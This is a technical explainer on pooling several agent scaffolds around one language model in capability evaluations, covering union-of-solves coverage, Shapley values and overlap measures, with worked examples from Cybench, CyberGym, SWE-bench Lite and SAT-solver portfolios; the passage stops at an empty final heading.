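# Pooling AI agent scaffolds in capability evaluations: union coverage and subset selection

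## Models, scaffolds and the record of solved tasks

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. To learn whether it can do practical work, such as repairing a program or finding a security hole, testers give it *agentic tasks*, which take many steps. At each step, the model acts on a computer, gets back the result and picks its next action. Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, describe agent evaluations as tests of "whether models can use tools in a multi-turn feedback loop". The model needs other software, called a *scaffold*, to give it the task, carry out the actions it proposes and end the attempt. One model can work inside many scaffolds, and which tasks it solves depends partly on the scaffold. Pooling means running several scaffolds on the same tasks and counting a task as solved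 if at least one of them solved it.

In most older tests of language models, the input is fixed, the grader looks at the output once, and the environment doesn't change in response to the model, as Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*. In an agentic coding task, the model's edits change the files it is working on, so an early mistake carries over into later steps. Graders of agentic tasks usually check the computer's final state and ignore the model's closing message. In an example from Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a booking agent that writes "Your flight has been booked" succeeds only if the database holds a reservation.

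### What the scaffold does

Many writers call the scaffold a harness. A few use "scaffold" for what developers assemble before the attempt and "harness" for what runs it, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) drops the distinction because in practice the software keeps rebuilding the instructions and tool list during the attempt. An *evaluation harness*, which gives tasks to agents and collects the grades, is different because it wraps the agent rather than the model.

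Nearly every scaffold is built around a short loop. The scaffold sends the model its standing instructions, the task, a description of the available tools and the record of everything so far. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as opening a file or running a command. If it requests a tool, the scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the record, checks whether the record has grown too long and repeats the loop. Each pass through the loop is called a turn. The scaffold in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, works this way. The loop needs very little code. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding scaffolds and puts the smallest, a research tool called mini-SWE-agent, at roughly 100 lines.

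Scaffolds differ in what they add to the loop, starting with tools. Mini-SWE-agent provides only a shell, a command line where the model can type any command. Barbaste and colleagues counted 43 tools in Anthropic's product Claude Code. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, found between 0 and 37 tools in thirteen open-source scaffolds. Aider, the one with none, has a human user choose the files and extracts edits from the model's text. These counts somewhat exaggerate the differences, since a shell alone is enough to read, search, edit and run code. Small mismatches between a scaffold's instructions and its tools can matter more. According to *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026), OpenAI's scaffold Codex instructs the model to edit files with a tool named apply_patch even when the list of tools it sends leaves that tool out. In one recorded attempt, a Qwen model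 (from the Chinese company Alibaba) had its edit refused for this reason. It solved the task by changing the file through the shell instead, but a model that kept calling apply_patch would have failed.

Scaffolds also differ in how they handle long records. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). Every opened file and test log takes up some of it. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compare three scaffolds that treat a full window differently: mini-SWE-agent stops, while Claude Code and another product, OpenCode, compact the record by replacing older material with something shorter, then continue. Rombaut counted seven ways of compacting.

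Scaffolds also limit turns, time and money. Mistral Vibe, from the French company Mistral, has separate caps on turns, tokens and price. The open-source scaffold Hermes allows 90 turns by default, and Google's Gemini CLI allows 100. The scaffold Pi has no cap.

An attempt usually ends when the model replies without requesting a tool, which can happen before it has solved the task. To guard against this, the Hermes scaffold rejects a final answer if the model has changed code without producing fresh evidence that the code works, and sends the model back into the loop. Other rules end attempts that are stuck. Gemini CLI, for example, aborts after five identical tool calls.

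### One task in two scaffolds

Suppose a calendar program crashes whenever a user enters a yearly event on 29 February. The task consists of the program's source code and the user's complaint. The grader is a set of tests that the model never sees. Some fail on the faulty program and should pass after the repair; the rest already pass and must keep passing.

Scaffold A and scaffold B run the same model on this task, and both give it a shell. A keeps the full record of the run in the context window and stops when the window is full. B starts shortening old tool results when the window is half full, keeping the first and last lines of each and leaving the newest few results intact.

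Both attempts begin the same way. The model searches the code for the word "yearly", opens three files, and runs the program's own tests, which print several thousand lines. None of the three files contains the fault. The search then leads to a long date-handling file in another folder.

Scaffold A keeps the full test log in the record and resends it to the model at every turn. When the model tries to open the date-handling file, the file does not fit. The attempt ends before the model has changed a line, and the hidden tests fail. Scaffold B has by now cut the log to a few lines, so the file fits. The model finds the function that adds a year to a date, adds a rule for leap days, reruns the tests and marks the task as finished, and the hidden tests pass.

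Both scaffolds used the same model. The example is invented, but the mechanism is real. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) built two set-ups that differ in this way, among others, and notes that shortening can also hide a detail the model needs later. If the only clue to the leap-day fault had been in the middle of the test log, scaffold B might have cut it and scaffold A kept it, so the example doesn't show that B is better in general.

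Chance also affects the result. A model normally draws each word at random from a range of likely ones, so two attempts under identical conditions diverge. On a second try in scaffold A, the model might have run one test instead of all of them, never printed the long log, and repaired the fault with room to spare.

### The solve table

Because of all this, evaluators need words for exactly what they tried. A *configuration* is one model in one scaffold with fixed settings and a fixed budget. A *run* is one attempt by one configuration at one task, graded pass or fail. (Usage varies. Anthropic calls a single attempt a trial, and so do Liu and Han, who keep "run" for a pass through the whole set of tasks.)

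A *solve table* records the runs of several scaffolds around the same model. Each row is a task, each column is a scaffold, and each cell holds the grade. The invented example below has one run per cell, and its third row is the leap-day crash.

| Task | Scaffold A | Scaffold B | Scaffold C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wrong page numbers in a printed report | pass | pass | pass |
| 2. Missing command-line option | pass | pass | fail |
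| 3. Leap-day crash in a calendar | fail | pass | fail |
| 4. Overlapping buttons on a web page | fail | fail | pass |
| 5. Lost data when two users save at once | fail | fail | fail |
| **Tasks passed** | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The *average score* is the pass rate across all runs, which is 7 of 15, or about 47%. It describes the typical scaffold in the table, so it depends on which scaffolds the table includes. Adding a fourth scaffold that failed every task would lower it to 35% without any change in the model. The *best single score* is scaffold B's 60%. Adding a poor scaffold cannot lower this score, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck.

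The rows show which tasks each scaffold passed, which the column totals leave out. Scaffolds A and C each passed two tasks, but only the first task was common to both, and C passed the fourth, which the best scaffold failed. No scaffold solved the fifth, and that row alone does not show why. The task may be beyond the model, all three scaffolds may lack something it requires, or the task may be broken. Anthropic's guide advises suspecting the task first when a leading model fails it in every one of many runs, but three failures are too few to apply that advice.

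*Pass@1* is the probability that a single run of a configuration passes a task. For a set of tasks, evaluators average that probability over the tasks. With one run per task, the share of passes in a configuration's column is a noisy estimate of this average. With ten runs per task, evaluators calculate the share of passes on each task and average those shares. More runs make the estimate more precise but don't tend to raise it.

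*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs of the same configuration passes. It never falls as k grows, but how fast it rises depends on how the configuration's successes are spread across tasks, which pass@1 doesn't show. For example, two configurations might both have a pass@1 of 50%. If the first always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass@k stays at 50% however many runs it gets. If the second has an even chance on every task, after several runs it will have passed nearly all of them at least once.

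### When columns are comparable

A difference between two columns can be attributed to the scaffolds only if nothing else differs. The model version is hard to keep fixed. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that some providers replace the model behind an unchanged name without notice, and that services which resell access to many models may supply differently compressed copies under one name. Many models also have a setting for *reasoning effort*, which controls how much they work through a problem before replying. If one scaffold sets it to high and another leaves it at medium, the columns compare settings as well as scaffolds. Liu and Han set it to high in all three of their scaffolds wherever the model accepted such a setting. They also pinned each scaffold's version, which is sensible because such software can, by a figure they cite, have more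 than two releases a day.

All runs must use the same tasks, starting files and access rules. A model with internet access could download the published fix for a bug. Hamin and Edelman therefore recommend that each benchmark have standard rules on what agents may use.

A fixed budget limits how much each scaffold can use, but actual use will still differ because some scaffolds carry on where others give up. The unit of the budget also matters. A cap on turns ignores how much text a scaffold sends per turn, while a cap on dollars leaves fewer turns for a scaffold that sends pages of instructions every time. Neither unit suits every purpose, so evaluators should state which they used.

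Finally, every column needs the same grader and the same rules for runs that go wrong. Liu and Han score a run that hits a limit like any other, so it usually counts as a fail, but they leave out a run lost to a fault in the testing equipment. In a solve table, such a run is an empty cell, since marking it as a fail would blame the scaffold for a fault it didn't cause. A broken scaffold is harder to notice because, as Kapoor and colleagues warn, it can fail silently and leave a column of fails that look genuine.

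Evaluators who mean to change one condition can easily change others too. *Harness or Model?* (2026) describes a test of whether a lower cap on the length of tool results would change a scaffold's costs. The test runs also differed from the main runs in other ways: they took place on a different day, with eight tasks in parallel instead of twelve and one repeat instead of two. The stored records kept only the first 2,000 characters of each tool result, so nobody could tell whether the cap had ever taken effect. The paper reports the test as inconclusive.

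### Why evaluators pool

Someone choosing a coding product needs to know only how often that product's model succeeds with that product's scaffold. But a failure with one scaffold is weak evidence that a model cannot find a certain kind of security hole at all, because the scaffold may be the cause. Anthropic's guide similarly distinguishes tasks that test "Can we do this at all?" from tasks that test whether an agent still does something reliably. Scaffolds can change a model's score by tens of points, so an evaluator who tries only one risks mistaking its limits for the model's. Pooling runs the model with several scaffolds and records every task it solves with any of them. However, the pooled score no longer describes any single system that a person could use.

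## Union-of-solves coverage

To get a pooled score, evaluators merge the columns of the solve table. Suppose m scaffolds ran on the same n tasks. Scaffold i has a *solve set*, written Sᵢ, which contains the tasks it passed in the recorded runs. The *union-of-solves coverage*, or *union* for short, is the number of tasks that appear in at least one solve set:

U = |S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₘ|

The symbol ∪ means the union of two sets, and the vertical bars denote the number of tasks in the result. A task counts once, no matter how many scaffolds passed it. Evaluators often report U/n as a percentage.

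In the invented table with the leap-day crash, the three solve sets together contain tasks 1 to 4, so the union is 4 of 5, or 80%. Only task 1 is in all three sets. That gives four ways to summarise the same fifteen runs:

| Measure | Calculation | Invented table | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by all | Tasks in every solve set ÷ tasks | 20% | How many tasks pass whichever of these scaffolds one uses? |
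| Average score | Passes ÷ runs | 47% | How well does a scaffold picked at random from the pool do? |
| Best single score | Largest solve set ÷ tasks | 60% | How well does the strongest scaffold do by itself? |
| Union | Tasks in at least one solve set ÷ tasks | 80% | How many tasks has the model passed in any of these scaffolds? |

The four figures can tie, but their order never changes. Adding a scaffold to the pool can never lower the union or raise the number of tasks solved by all scaffolds, while the average can move either way. Twenty weak scaffolds may well have a higher union than three good ones, so a union means little unless the evaluator also states how many scaffolds and runs went into it.

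Reaching the union score would take an *oracle selector*, a hypothetical procedure that examines all the runs on a task and picks a passing one whenever one exists. No single scaffold chosen in advance could have reached that score.

### Four scaffolds on Cybench, then a fifth

In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran one model in several scaffolds on challenges from Cybench, a benchmark of capture-the-flag exercises. To pass an exercise, the agent has to break a cipher, a website or a program to find a hidden string called the flag. The team used the 33 of Cybench's 40 challenges that worked from start to finish in automated checks.

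The model was alias2-mini, from the Spanish security company Alias Robotics. The team chose a model of middling strength because they reasoned that a leading one would solve the easier challenges in any scaffold, leaving little difference to measure. Leading models are indeed now too strong for the benchmark. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's security tests, Claude Opus 4.6 passed all 35 of the Cybench challenges it was tested on.

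Of the four main scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex CLI give the model an open shell and a long loop to work in, while CAI, a framework for security work, offers a small set of tools and stops after 100 turns or $10. GCAI is a stripped-down descendant of CAI, with five tools and 1,344 lines of code. A language model wrote GCAI by repeatedly editing the code, and the developers' software kept only edits that improved the score on a set of Cybench training challenges.

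Each scaffold ran once per challenge in its own isolated container. The time limit came from Cybench's estimate for the challenge, so it was the same for every scaffold. All requests to the model went through one local program, which translated between the scaffolds' message formats and kept a common log. The team also locked or deleted the files that contained flags so that agents couldn't read the answers off the disk.

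The scaffolds had equal time, but the amount of effort within it differed. CAI could reach its own caps long before time ran out, while GCAI restarted after each failed attempt until time was up, so one run could include several tries. Claude Code and Codex ran on a model that neither was designed for.

Most of the paper's authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes the model, CAI and GCAI. They conclude that the best harness is a combination of scaffolds, and the paper is about CSI, their software for combining them. This is a reason for some caution about the conclusion, though the company's own scaffolds had the lowest individual scores. Of the 33 challenges, Claude Code and Codex each solved 15 (45%), GCAI solved 10 and CAI solved 7, for an average of 11.75 (36%). The union of their solves is 17 challenges (52%).

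The breakdown by challenge is more useful than the totals:

| Scaffolds that solved the challenge | Number of challenges |
|---|---|
| Claude Code only | 1 |
| Codex only | 1 |
| CAI only | 1 |
| Claude Code and Codex | 2 |
| Claude Code, Codex and CAI | 2 |
| Claude Code, Codex and GCAI | 6 |
| All four | 4 |
| None | 16 |
| **Total** | **33** |

These counts come from the paper's challenge-by-challenge record. Its totals match the headline scores, but other tables in the paper conflict with it.

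Claude Code missed two of the 17 challenges in the union. Codex alone solved one of them, and CAI alone solved the other. CAI had the lowest total of the four scaffolds, yet it solved a challenge that the other three failed, and one from the second-easiest of Cybench's five difficulty tiers. With one run per cell, that may be luck.

The team also ran a fifth scaffold, Mistral Vibe, under the same time limits and safeguards. It solved 10 challenges, nine of which were already in the union. The tenth raised the union to 18, while the best single score stayed at 15 and the average fell from 11.75 to 11.4. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe the 16 challenges that the first four scaffolds failed as the model's "hard ceiling" under those four. The ceiling is specific to those scaffolds, since Mistral Vibe solved one of the 16 with the same model.

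### What the union would be under nesting and independence

Whether 17 is a large union depends on the scores that produced it. Two calculations help to place it.

In the first, the solve sets are *nested*, meaning each scaffold solves only challenges that every stronger scaffold also solves, and scaffolds with equal scores solve the same ones. Pooling would then add nothing to the best scaffold's 15 solves, so the union would be 15, the lowest value these four scores allow.

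In the second, the scaffolds pass challenges *independently*, each at its own overall rate. Knowing that Codex passed a challenge would then give no hint about whether CAI did. The pool misses a challenge only when all four scaffolds miss it, and the chance of that is the product of their failure rates:

(18/33) × (18/33) × (23/33) × (26/33) ≈ 0.163

On average, the pool would miss about 5.4 of the 33 challenges and solve about 27.6. (This isn't the highest possible union. The four scaffolds had 47 passes between them, enough to cover all 33 challenges if they had overlapped less.)

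The actual union is two challenges above the nested value and more than ten below the independent one. It is closer to the nested value because the scaffolds tended to solve and fail the same challenges. All four solved the same four challenges, where independence predicts fewer than one, and all four failed the same 16, where independence predicts five or six. The choice among these scaffolds therefore made no difference to the recorded result on 20 of the 33 challenges.

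The most likely explanation is that the scaffolds share a model, so they tend to succeed and fail on the same challenges. Claude Code and Codex each solved six of the seven challenges in the easiest tier, while CAI solved none in the two hardest. An easy challenge that all four scaffolds solve adds only one solve to the union, and a challenge that requires cryptography the model can't do adds none.

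For two scaffolds, a short formula gives the size of this effect. Let a and b be the pass rates of scaffolds A and B over the whole task set. On any particular task, each scaffold has its own chance of passing, which may be higher or lower than its overall rate. If the two runs on a task don't influence each other, the expected union, as a share of all tasks, is

a + b − ab − Cov

The first three terms are the union under independence. *Cov* is the covariance between the two scaffolds' chances of passing. It is positive when tasks that are easier for A also tend to be easier for B, and the larger it is, the smaller the union.

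Suppose scaffolds A and B both score 50%. If every task is a coin flip for both, the covariance between their per-task pass probabilities is zero and the expected union is 75%. If half the tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of passing in either scaffold, and half are hard, with a 10% chance, each scaffold still scores 50%, but the covariance is 0.16 and the expected union drops to 59%. If the easy tasks are certain and the hard ones impossible, the expected union drops to 50%, and the second scaffold adds no solves. The individual scores are the same in all three cases, so they are not enough to calculate the union.

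Scaffolds that search, test and manage the context window in quite different ways may still fail the same tasks, so a low union does not prove that they work alike. A high union can also make scaffolds seem more different than they are, because the formula holds even if A and B are copies of the same scaffold whose runs differ only by chance.

Under independence, the covariance is zero. It is negative if A tends to be strong where B is weak, and the union then exceeds the independent value. That could happen with two specialised scaffolds, such as one built for websites and one for ciphers. In the Cybench results, however, every pair of scaffolds solved more of the same challenges than expected under independence. CAI and GCAI had the smallest overlap, with four challenges in common against an expected two.

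### CyberGym

A gain of two challenges is weak evidence for general conclusions. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) pooled scaffolds on a far larger benchmark of 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. The agent receives a program's source code and a short description of a flaw, and must write an input that crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one.

The team ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in four scaffolds, with limits set so that each cost about $2 per task on average. OpenHands and Codex CLI are general coding agents, while EnIGMA and the Cybench agent (which shares its name with the benchmark above) were designed for capture-the-flag exercises. EnIGMA passed 7.2% of the tasks, Codex CLI 7.4%, the Cybench agent 9.0% and OpenHands 9.4%. The union of their solves covered 18.4% of the tasks, or about 277, nearly double the best single score. An earlier version of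 the paper (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *CyberGym*) reported a union of 18.5%, a difference of one or two tasks.

Wang and colleagues take the result as a sign that the agents overlap little and have complementary abilities. They also found that the agents worked differently. For example, OpenHands tended to chain several shell commands in one call, while the two capture-the-flag agents relied more on writing scripts.

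However, low scores partly explain the small overlap. Two scaffolds that each pass 9% of tasks independently would have less than 1% of all tasks in common. The union of CyberGym's four scaffolds would be 9.4% if the best scaffold solved every task the others solved, and about 29% if the scaffolds passed tasks independently. The observed union is 18.4%, a little under halfway between the two. Pooling therefore covered more tasks than the best scaffold alone, but the scaffolds solved the same tasks more often than independence predicts.

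Tasks in this benchmark vary widely in difficulty. Each has a known input that triggers the crash, and short inputs are easier to construct than long ones. GPT-4.1 in OpenHands solved 43.5% of the tasks whose known input was under 10 bytes, but only 2.7% of those whose known input was 100,000 bytes or more. The other scaffolds probably had similar trouble with long inputs. If so, many of their passes would have been on the same short-input tasks.

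The same paper also reports a union across models rather than scaffolds. Eleven models, all running in OpenHands, together solved 27.2% of the tasks, while the best single model solved 17.9%. This shows that different models solve different tasks, but it doesn't show how much the scaffold limited any one model's performance.

### Five scaffolds on SWE-bench Lite

Outside security, *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang et al., 2026) compared five leading open-source scaffolds on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues from real software projects. For each issue, the agent has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. All five used OpenAI's GPT-4o but differed in their prompts, workflows and tools.

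The best scaffold solved 147 issues, and the other four solved between 102 and 119 each. The five together solved 184 issues, and all five solved 52 of them. The union would have been 147 if the solve sets had been nested, and between 271 and 280 if passes had been independent, depending on the exact scores of the other four scaffolds. With independent passes, all five would have solved only two to four of the same issues. As on Cybench, the actual union is much closer to the nested value.

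Hao and colleagues made this comparison to motivate ReCreate, their system for rewriting scaffolds automatically. They call the 37 issues that the best scaffold missed and another solved "scaffold-fixable headroom". The data partly support this description. Setting chance aside, each of the 37 issues could be solved with at least one existing scaffold. But the data don't show that one improved scaffold could solve all 184, because a change that helps solve one issue can make the agent fail another.

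### Absolute and relative gains

The three comparisons look very different depending on how one expresses the gain:

| | Cybench, alias2-mini | CyberGym, GPT-4.1 | SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 33 | 1,507 | 300 |
| Scaffolds | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Best single score | 45.5% | 9.4% | 49.0% |
| Union | 51.5% | 18.4% | 61.3% |
| Absolute gain | 6.1 points | 9.0 points | 12.3 points |
| Relative gain | 13% | 96% | 25% |
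| Share of the best scaffold's failures that another scaffold solved | 11% | 10% | 24% |

The *absolute gain* is the union minus the best single score. The *relative gain* is that difference divided by the best single score. CyberGym has by far the largest relative gain, but SWE-bench Lite has the largest absolute gain. On CyberGym, the other scaffolds solved only one in ten of the tasks that the best scaffold failed, the lowest share of the three benchmarks.

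The relative gain on CyberGym looks so large mainly because the starting score is so low. If two independent scaffolds each have pass rate p, their union has pass rate 2p − p². The second scaffold therefore adds p(1 − p), a relative gain of 1 − p, which shrinks as p rises even though the scaffolds remain independent. At a pass rate of 5%, the second scaffold adds 4.75 points, a relative gain of 95%. At 50%, it adds 25 points, a relative gain of 50%. At 90%, it adds nine points, a relative gain of 10%.

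Low scores also leave more room for scaffolds to solve different tasks. Two scaffolds that each pass 9% of the tasks can have no solved tasks in common, whereas two that each pass 60% must overlap on at least 20% of all tasks.

Evaluators should therefore report the number of tasks gained and the best single score alongside any percentage gain. CyberGym's near-doubling represents roughly 136 additional tasks, while Cybench's 13% gain represents two. The pools also differ in size, model and kind of task, so readers cannot use the table to rank the benchmarks by how much scaffolds matter.

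CyberGym scores have since risen so far that pooling could no longer nearly double a leading model's score. The best result in the 2026 paper was 22.0%, for OpenAI's GPT-5 on a sample of 300 tasks. By November 2026, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 had passed 1,286 of the 1,507 tasks (85.3%) in a single complete run, which *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) analyses. The figure is 78.8% if a crash counts only when it comes from the intended flaw. Even a pool that solved every remaining task would raise the 85.3% score by less than 15 points, a relative gain of 17%. Pooling more scaffolds around Claude Opus 4.6 would add nothing to its score on the Cybench challenges it has already solved in full.

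## Marginal gain and redundancy among scaffolds

The union is a total for the whole pool, so it doesn't show how much each scaffold contributed. In the Cybench runs, GCAI solved 10 challenges and CAI solved 7, but dropping GCAI from the pool leaves the union at 17, while dropping CAI lowers it to 16. Which scaffold adds more therefore depends on whether we count all the challenges it solved or only those that no other scaffold in the pool solved.

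### Exclusive solves, marginal gain and the Shapley value

An *exclusive solve* is a task that exactly one scaffold in the pool passed. A scaffold's exclusive solves are the tasks the union would lose if evaluators removed only that scaffold. In the Cybench pool, Claude Code, Codex and CAI have one each, and GCAI has none.

*Marginal gain* is the number of new tasks a scaffold adds to those that a given set of scaffolds already covers. If C is that set and U(C) is its union, the marginal gain of scaffold i is

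U(C ∪ {i}) − U(C)

A scaffold's marginal gain depends on C, the pool it joins. GCAI adds ten challenges to an empty pool and six to a pool that holds only CAI. It adds none to a pool that includes Claude Code or Codex, because each of them solved everything GCAI solved. CAI adds seven challenges to an empty pool, three to a pool that holds only GCAI, and one to any pool that includes Claude Code or Codex. A scaffold's marginal gain never rises as the pool grows. It equals the scaffold's solve count if the scaffold joins first and its number of exclusive solves if it joins last.

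The *Shapley value* is a scaffold's average marginal gain over every order in which the scaffolds could join the pool. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Four scaffolds can join in 24 orders. GCAI comes first in six of them and adds ten challenges each time. In two orders it comes second, after CAI, and adds six. In the other 16 it adds nothing. Its Shapley value is (6 × 10 + 2 × 6) / 24 = 3. The same calculation for CAI gives (6 × 7 + 2 × 3 + 16 × 1) / 24 ≈ 2.67.

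Ten scaffolds can be added in more than 3.6 million orders, but the Shapley value for union coverage can be calculated without going through them all. Suppose r scaffolds solved a task. In any order, the first of those r to be added brings the task into the union, and the others add nothing for that task. Each of the r is equally likely to come first, so each gets an average credit of 1/r. A scaffold's Shapley value is the sum of these credits over the tasks it solved.

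| Scaffolds that solved the challenge | Challenges | Credit per challenge | Claude Code | Codex | GCAI | CAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code only | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | | | |
| Codex only | 1 | 1 | | 1.00 | | |
| CAI only | 1 | 1 | | | | 1.00 |
| Claude Code and Codex | 2 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | | |
| Claude Code, Codex and CAI | 2 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | | 0.67 |
| Claude Code, Codex and GCAI | 6 | 1/3 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | |
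| All four | 4 | 1/4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Shapley value** | **17** | | **5.67** | **5.67** | **3.00** | **2.67** |
| **Exclusive solves** | **3** | | **1** | **1** | **0** | **1** |

The Shapley values add up to 17, the number of challenges in the union, but only three of those challenges were solved by a single scaffold. GCAI has no exclusive solves, since at least two other scaffolds solved each of its ten challenges, but its partial credits add up to 3.00. CAI earned full credit for one challenge and partial credit for only six others.

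An evaluator who has all four scaffolds and wants to drop one should compare their exclusive solves. Dropping GCAI would lose no solved tasks. The Shapley value is useful for dividing credit for the pooled result among the scaffolds, but a high value does not show that a scaffold is needed.

Exclusive solves are also unreliable when each scaffold has run only once per challenge. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues later ran the same four scaffolds side by side, ending each challenge when one of them found the flag. The total was again 17, but no scaffold solved the challenge that only Codex had solved before, and one scaffold solved a challenge that all four had previously failed.

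### Duplicates in the pool

If an evaluator added a copy of Claude Code with the same recorded solves to the Cybench pool, the union would stay at 17. Both copies would solve the one challenge that only Claude Code had solved before, so neither would have an exclusive solve. An evaluator who counted only exclusive solves would then judge one of the two strongest scaffolds worthless. Removing either copy would leave the union unchanged, but removing both would reduce it to 16.

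The Shapley value handles the copies better, giving each 3.97, but together they hold 7.93 of the 17 credits, up from 5.67 for the original alone. Codex drops to 4.47, and GCAI and CAI both drop to 2.30. GCAI loses its lead over CAI even though the copy contributed no new solve. A Shapley value is meaningful only for a stated pool, because evaluators could raise one family's share of the credit by including several variants of it.

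Claude Code and Codex are close to duplicates on Cybench. Removing both would reduce the union from 17 solved challenges to 13, because each has one exclusive solve and two more challenges were solved by both but by no other scaffold. Removing scaffolds one at a time misses the loss of these shared solves, so evaluators should also test removing similar scaffolds as a group.

### Lessons from SAT solvers

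These measures come from research on *SAT solvers*, programs that determine whether a logical formula can be made true by some choice of true and false values for its variables. Different solvers do well on different formulas, so researchers combine them into *portfolios*. Regular competitions run every solver on the same formulas, which produces a solve table.

The field calls the oracle selector the *virtual best solver*. For each formula, it uses the competition entrant that did best. Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2012) point out in *Evaluating Component Solver Contributions to Portfolio-Based Algorithm Selectors* that nobody can run it on a new formula, because finding the best solver requires measuring every solver first.

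The 2005 and 2007 competitions rewarded solvers for solving formulas that others could not. In 2007, a solver called TTS solved 39 formulas, including 12 that no other entrant could solve, and won the silver medal. The bronze medallist, Minisat, solved 72. The organisers dropped the scoring rule for 2009.

Xu and colleagues applied the same idea to the solvers from the 2011 competition. They used SATzilla, a program that examines a formula and chooses a solver for it, and measured how many fewer formulas it solved when they left out one solver at a time. Among formulas designed to be difficult, the largest drop came from leaving out Sol, which had placed only 11th of 24 in the competition. SATzilla solved 8.1% fewer of these formulas without it. Among formulas from practical applications, SATzilla solved 0.4% fewer without the competition's winner and 1.6% fewer without the ninth-placed solver.

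The analysis also contains a real case of the duplicate problem. On randomly generated formulas, removing one of two nearly identical versions of the solver March did not reduce SATzilla's performance, and removing only the other reduced it by 0.2%, but removing both reduced it by 4.0%. A frequently used solver can also be largely replaceable. EagleUP produced 51.3% of SATzilla's solutions on these formulas, but removing it reduced performance by only 2.2% because other solvers could solve most of the same formulas.

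These figures measure solvers' contributions to a working selector, which can choose badly. In a few cases, removing a solver slightly improved SATzilla's performance, but it can never improve a union's coverage.

Rahwan and Michalak (2013), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Measure Contributions in Algorithm Portfolios*, objected that measuring each algorithm's contribution by removing it treats every algorithm as the last to join, which is impossible. In their example, four algorithms have a combined value of 200. Removing each in turn lowers the value by 30, 30, 20 and 20, which leaves half of the total unattributed. They proposed using the Shapley value instead, which gives 50, 50, 51.7 and 48.3. The third algorithm then ranks highest, even though removing it lowers the value by only 20.

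They also gave a formal reason for the choice. The Shapley value is the only measure with all four of these properties:

- The credits add up to the value of the whole portfolio.
- A solver that never improves any combination gets zero.
- Two solvers that make the same difference to every combination get the same credit.
- If the overall score is the sum of two scores, such as those on two sets of formulas, each solver's credit is the sum of its credits on the two.

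Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues (2016), in *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*, applied the Shapley value to four competitions held between 2009 and 2014. They scored solvers mainly by the number of formulas solved, with a bonus for speed too small to outweigh an additional solve. In the 2014 track for formulas designed to be difficult, SparrowToRiss had the highest Shapley value of the 33 solvers. It solved many formulas that few others could, but none that it alone could solve. Two versions of another solver, Riss, had identical results, so each had zero marginal gain when added to all the others. Each still had a Shapley value of 6.9, which suggests that a portfolio could benefit from including one of them.

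A total score can hide much of a solver's contribution. In the 2013 applications track, minipure had the third-lowest number of solves but the second-highest Shapley value. The measures sometimes agree, as in the 2014 random track, where dimetheus ranked first on all three measures and solved 16 formulas that no other solver did.

Fréchette and colleagues caution that Shapley values are not an automatic method for building a portfolio. Choosing a subset of scaffolds is a separate problem, because each choice changes what the remaining scaffolds can add.

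### How much two scaffolds overlap

*Jaccard similarity* measures the overlap between two solve sets. It is the number of tasks both scaffolds solved divided by the number that at least one of them solved:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity is 0 if the sets share nothing and 1 if they are identical. The next table gives the similarities on Cybench and the approximate values that independent passes would produce at the same solve counts.

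| Pair | Solved by both | Solved by either | Jaccard similarity | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and Codex | 14 | 16 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Claude Code or Codex, with GCAI | 10 | 15 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Claude Code or Codex, with CAI | 6 | 16 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| GCAI and CAI | 4 | 13 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

These values follow from the challenge-by-challenge record, not from the paper's printed table of similarities, which conflicts with it.

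Jaccard similarity can be a misleading measure of redundancy. Claude Code solves all 10 of the challenges GCAI solves and 5 more, so GCAI adds nothing to it. Their similarity is still only 0.67, the highest value possible with solve counts of 10 and 15. GCAI and CAI have the least similar solve sets, but together they cover only 13 challenges, fewer than Claude Code covers alone.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recommend adding the scaffold whose design is most unlike those already in the pool, even if it scores poorly. They give GCAI as an example, but in their own results it adds nothing to either Claude Code or Codex. CAI fits the advice better, though only by one challenge.

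Similarity also depends on how many tasks the scaffolds pass. If two scaffolds each pass a share p of the tasks independently, their expected similarity is about p / (2 − p), which is 0.05 when both pass 10% of the tasks and 0.82 when both pass 90%. A similarity of 0.8 is therefore about what independence would produce for two strong scaffolds, but it would be far higher than expected for two weak ones.

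Differences in task difficulty also raise the similarity, just as they shrink the union. For two scaffolds that each score 50%, the similarity is about 0.33 if each has a 50% chance of solving every task, and about 0.69 if each has a 90% chance on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the rest. Two copies of one scaffold would give the same figures. A Jaccard similarity is therefore informative only alongside the two solve counts and, ideally, the similarity between repeated runs of one scaffold.

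### Equal scores on CORE-Bench

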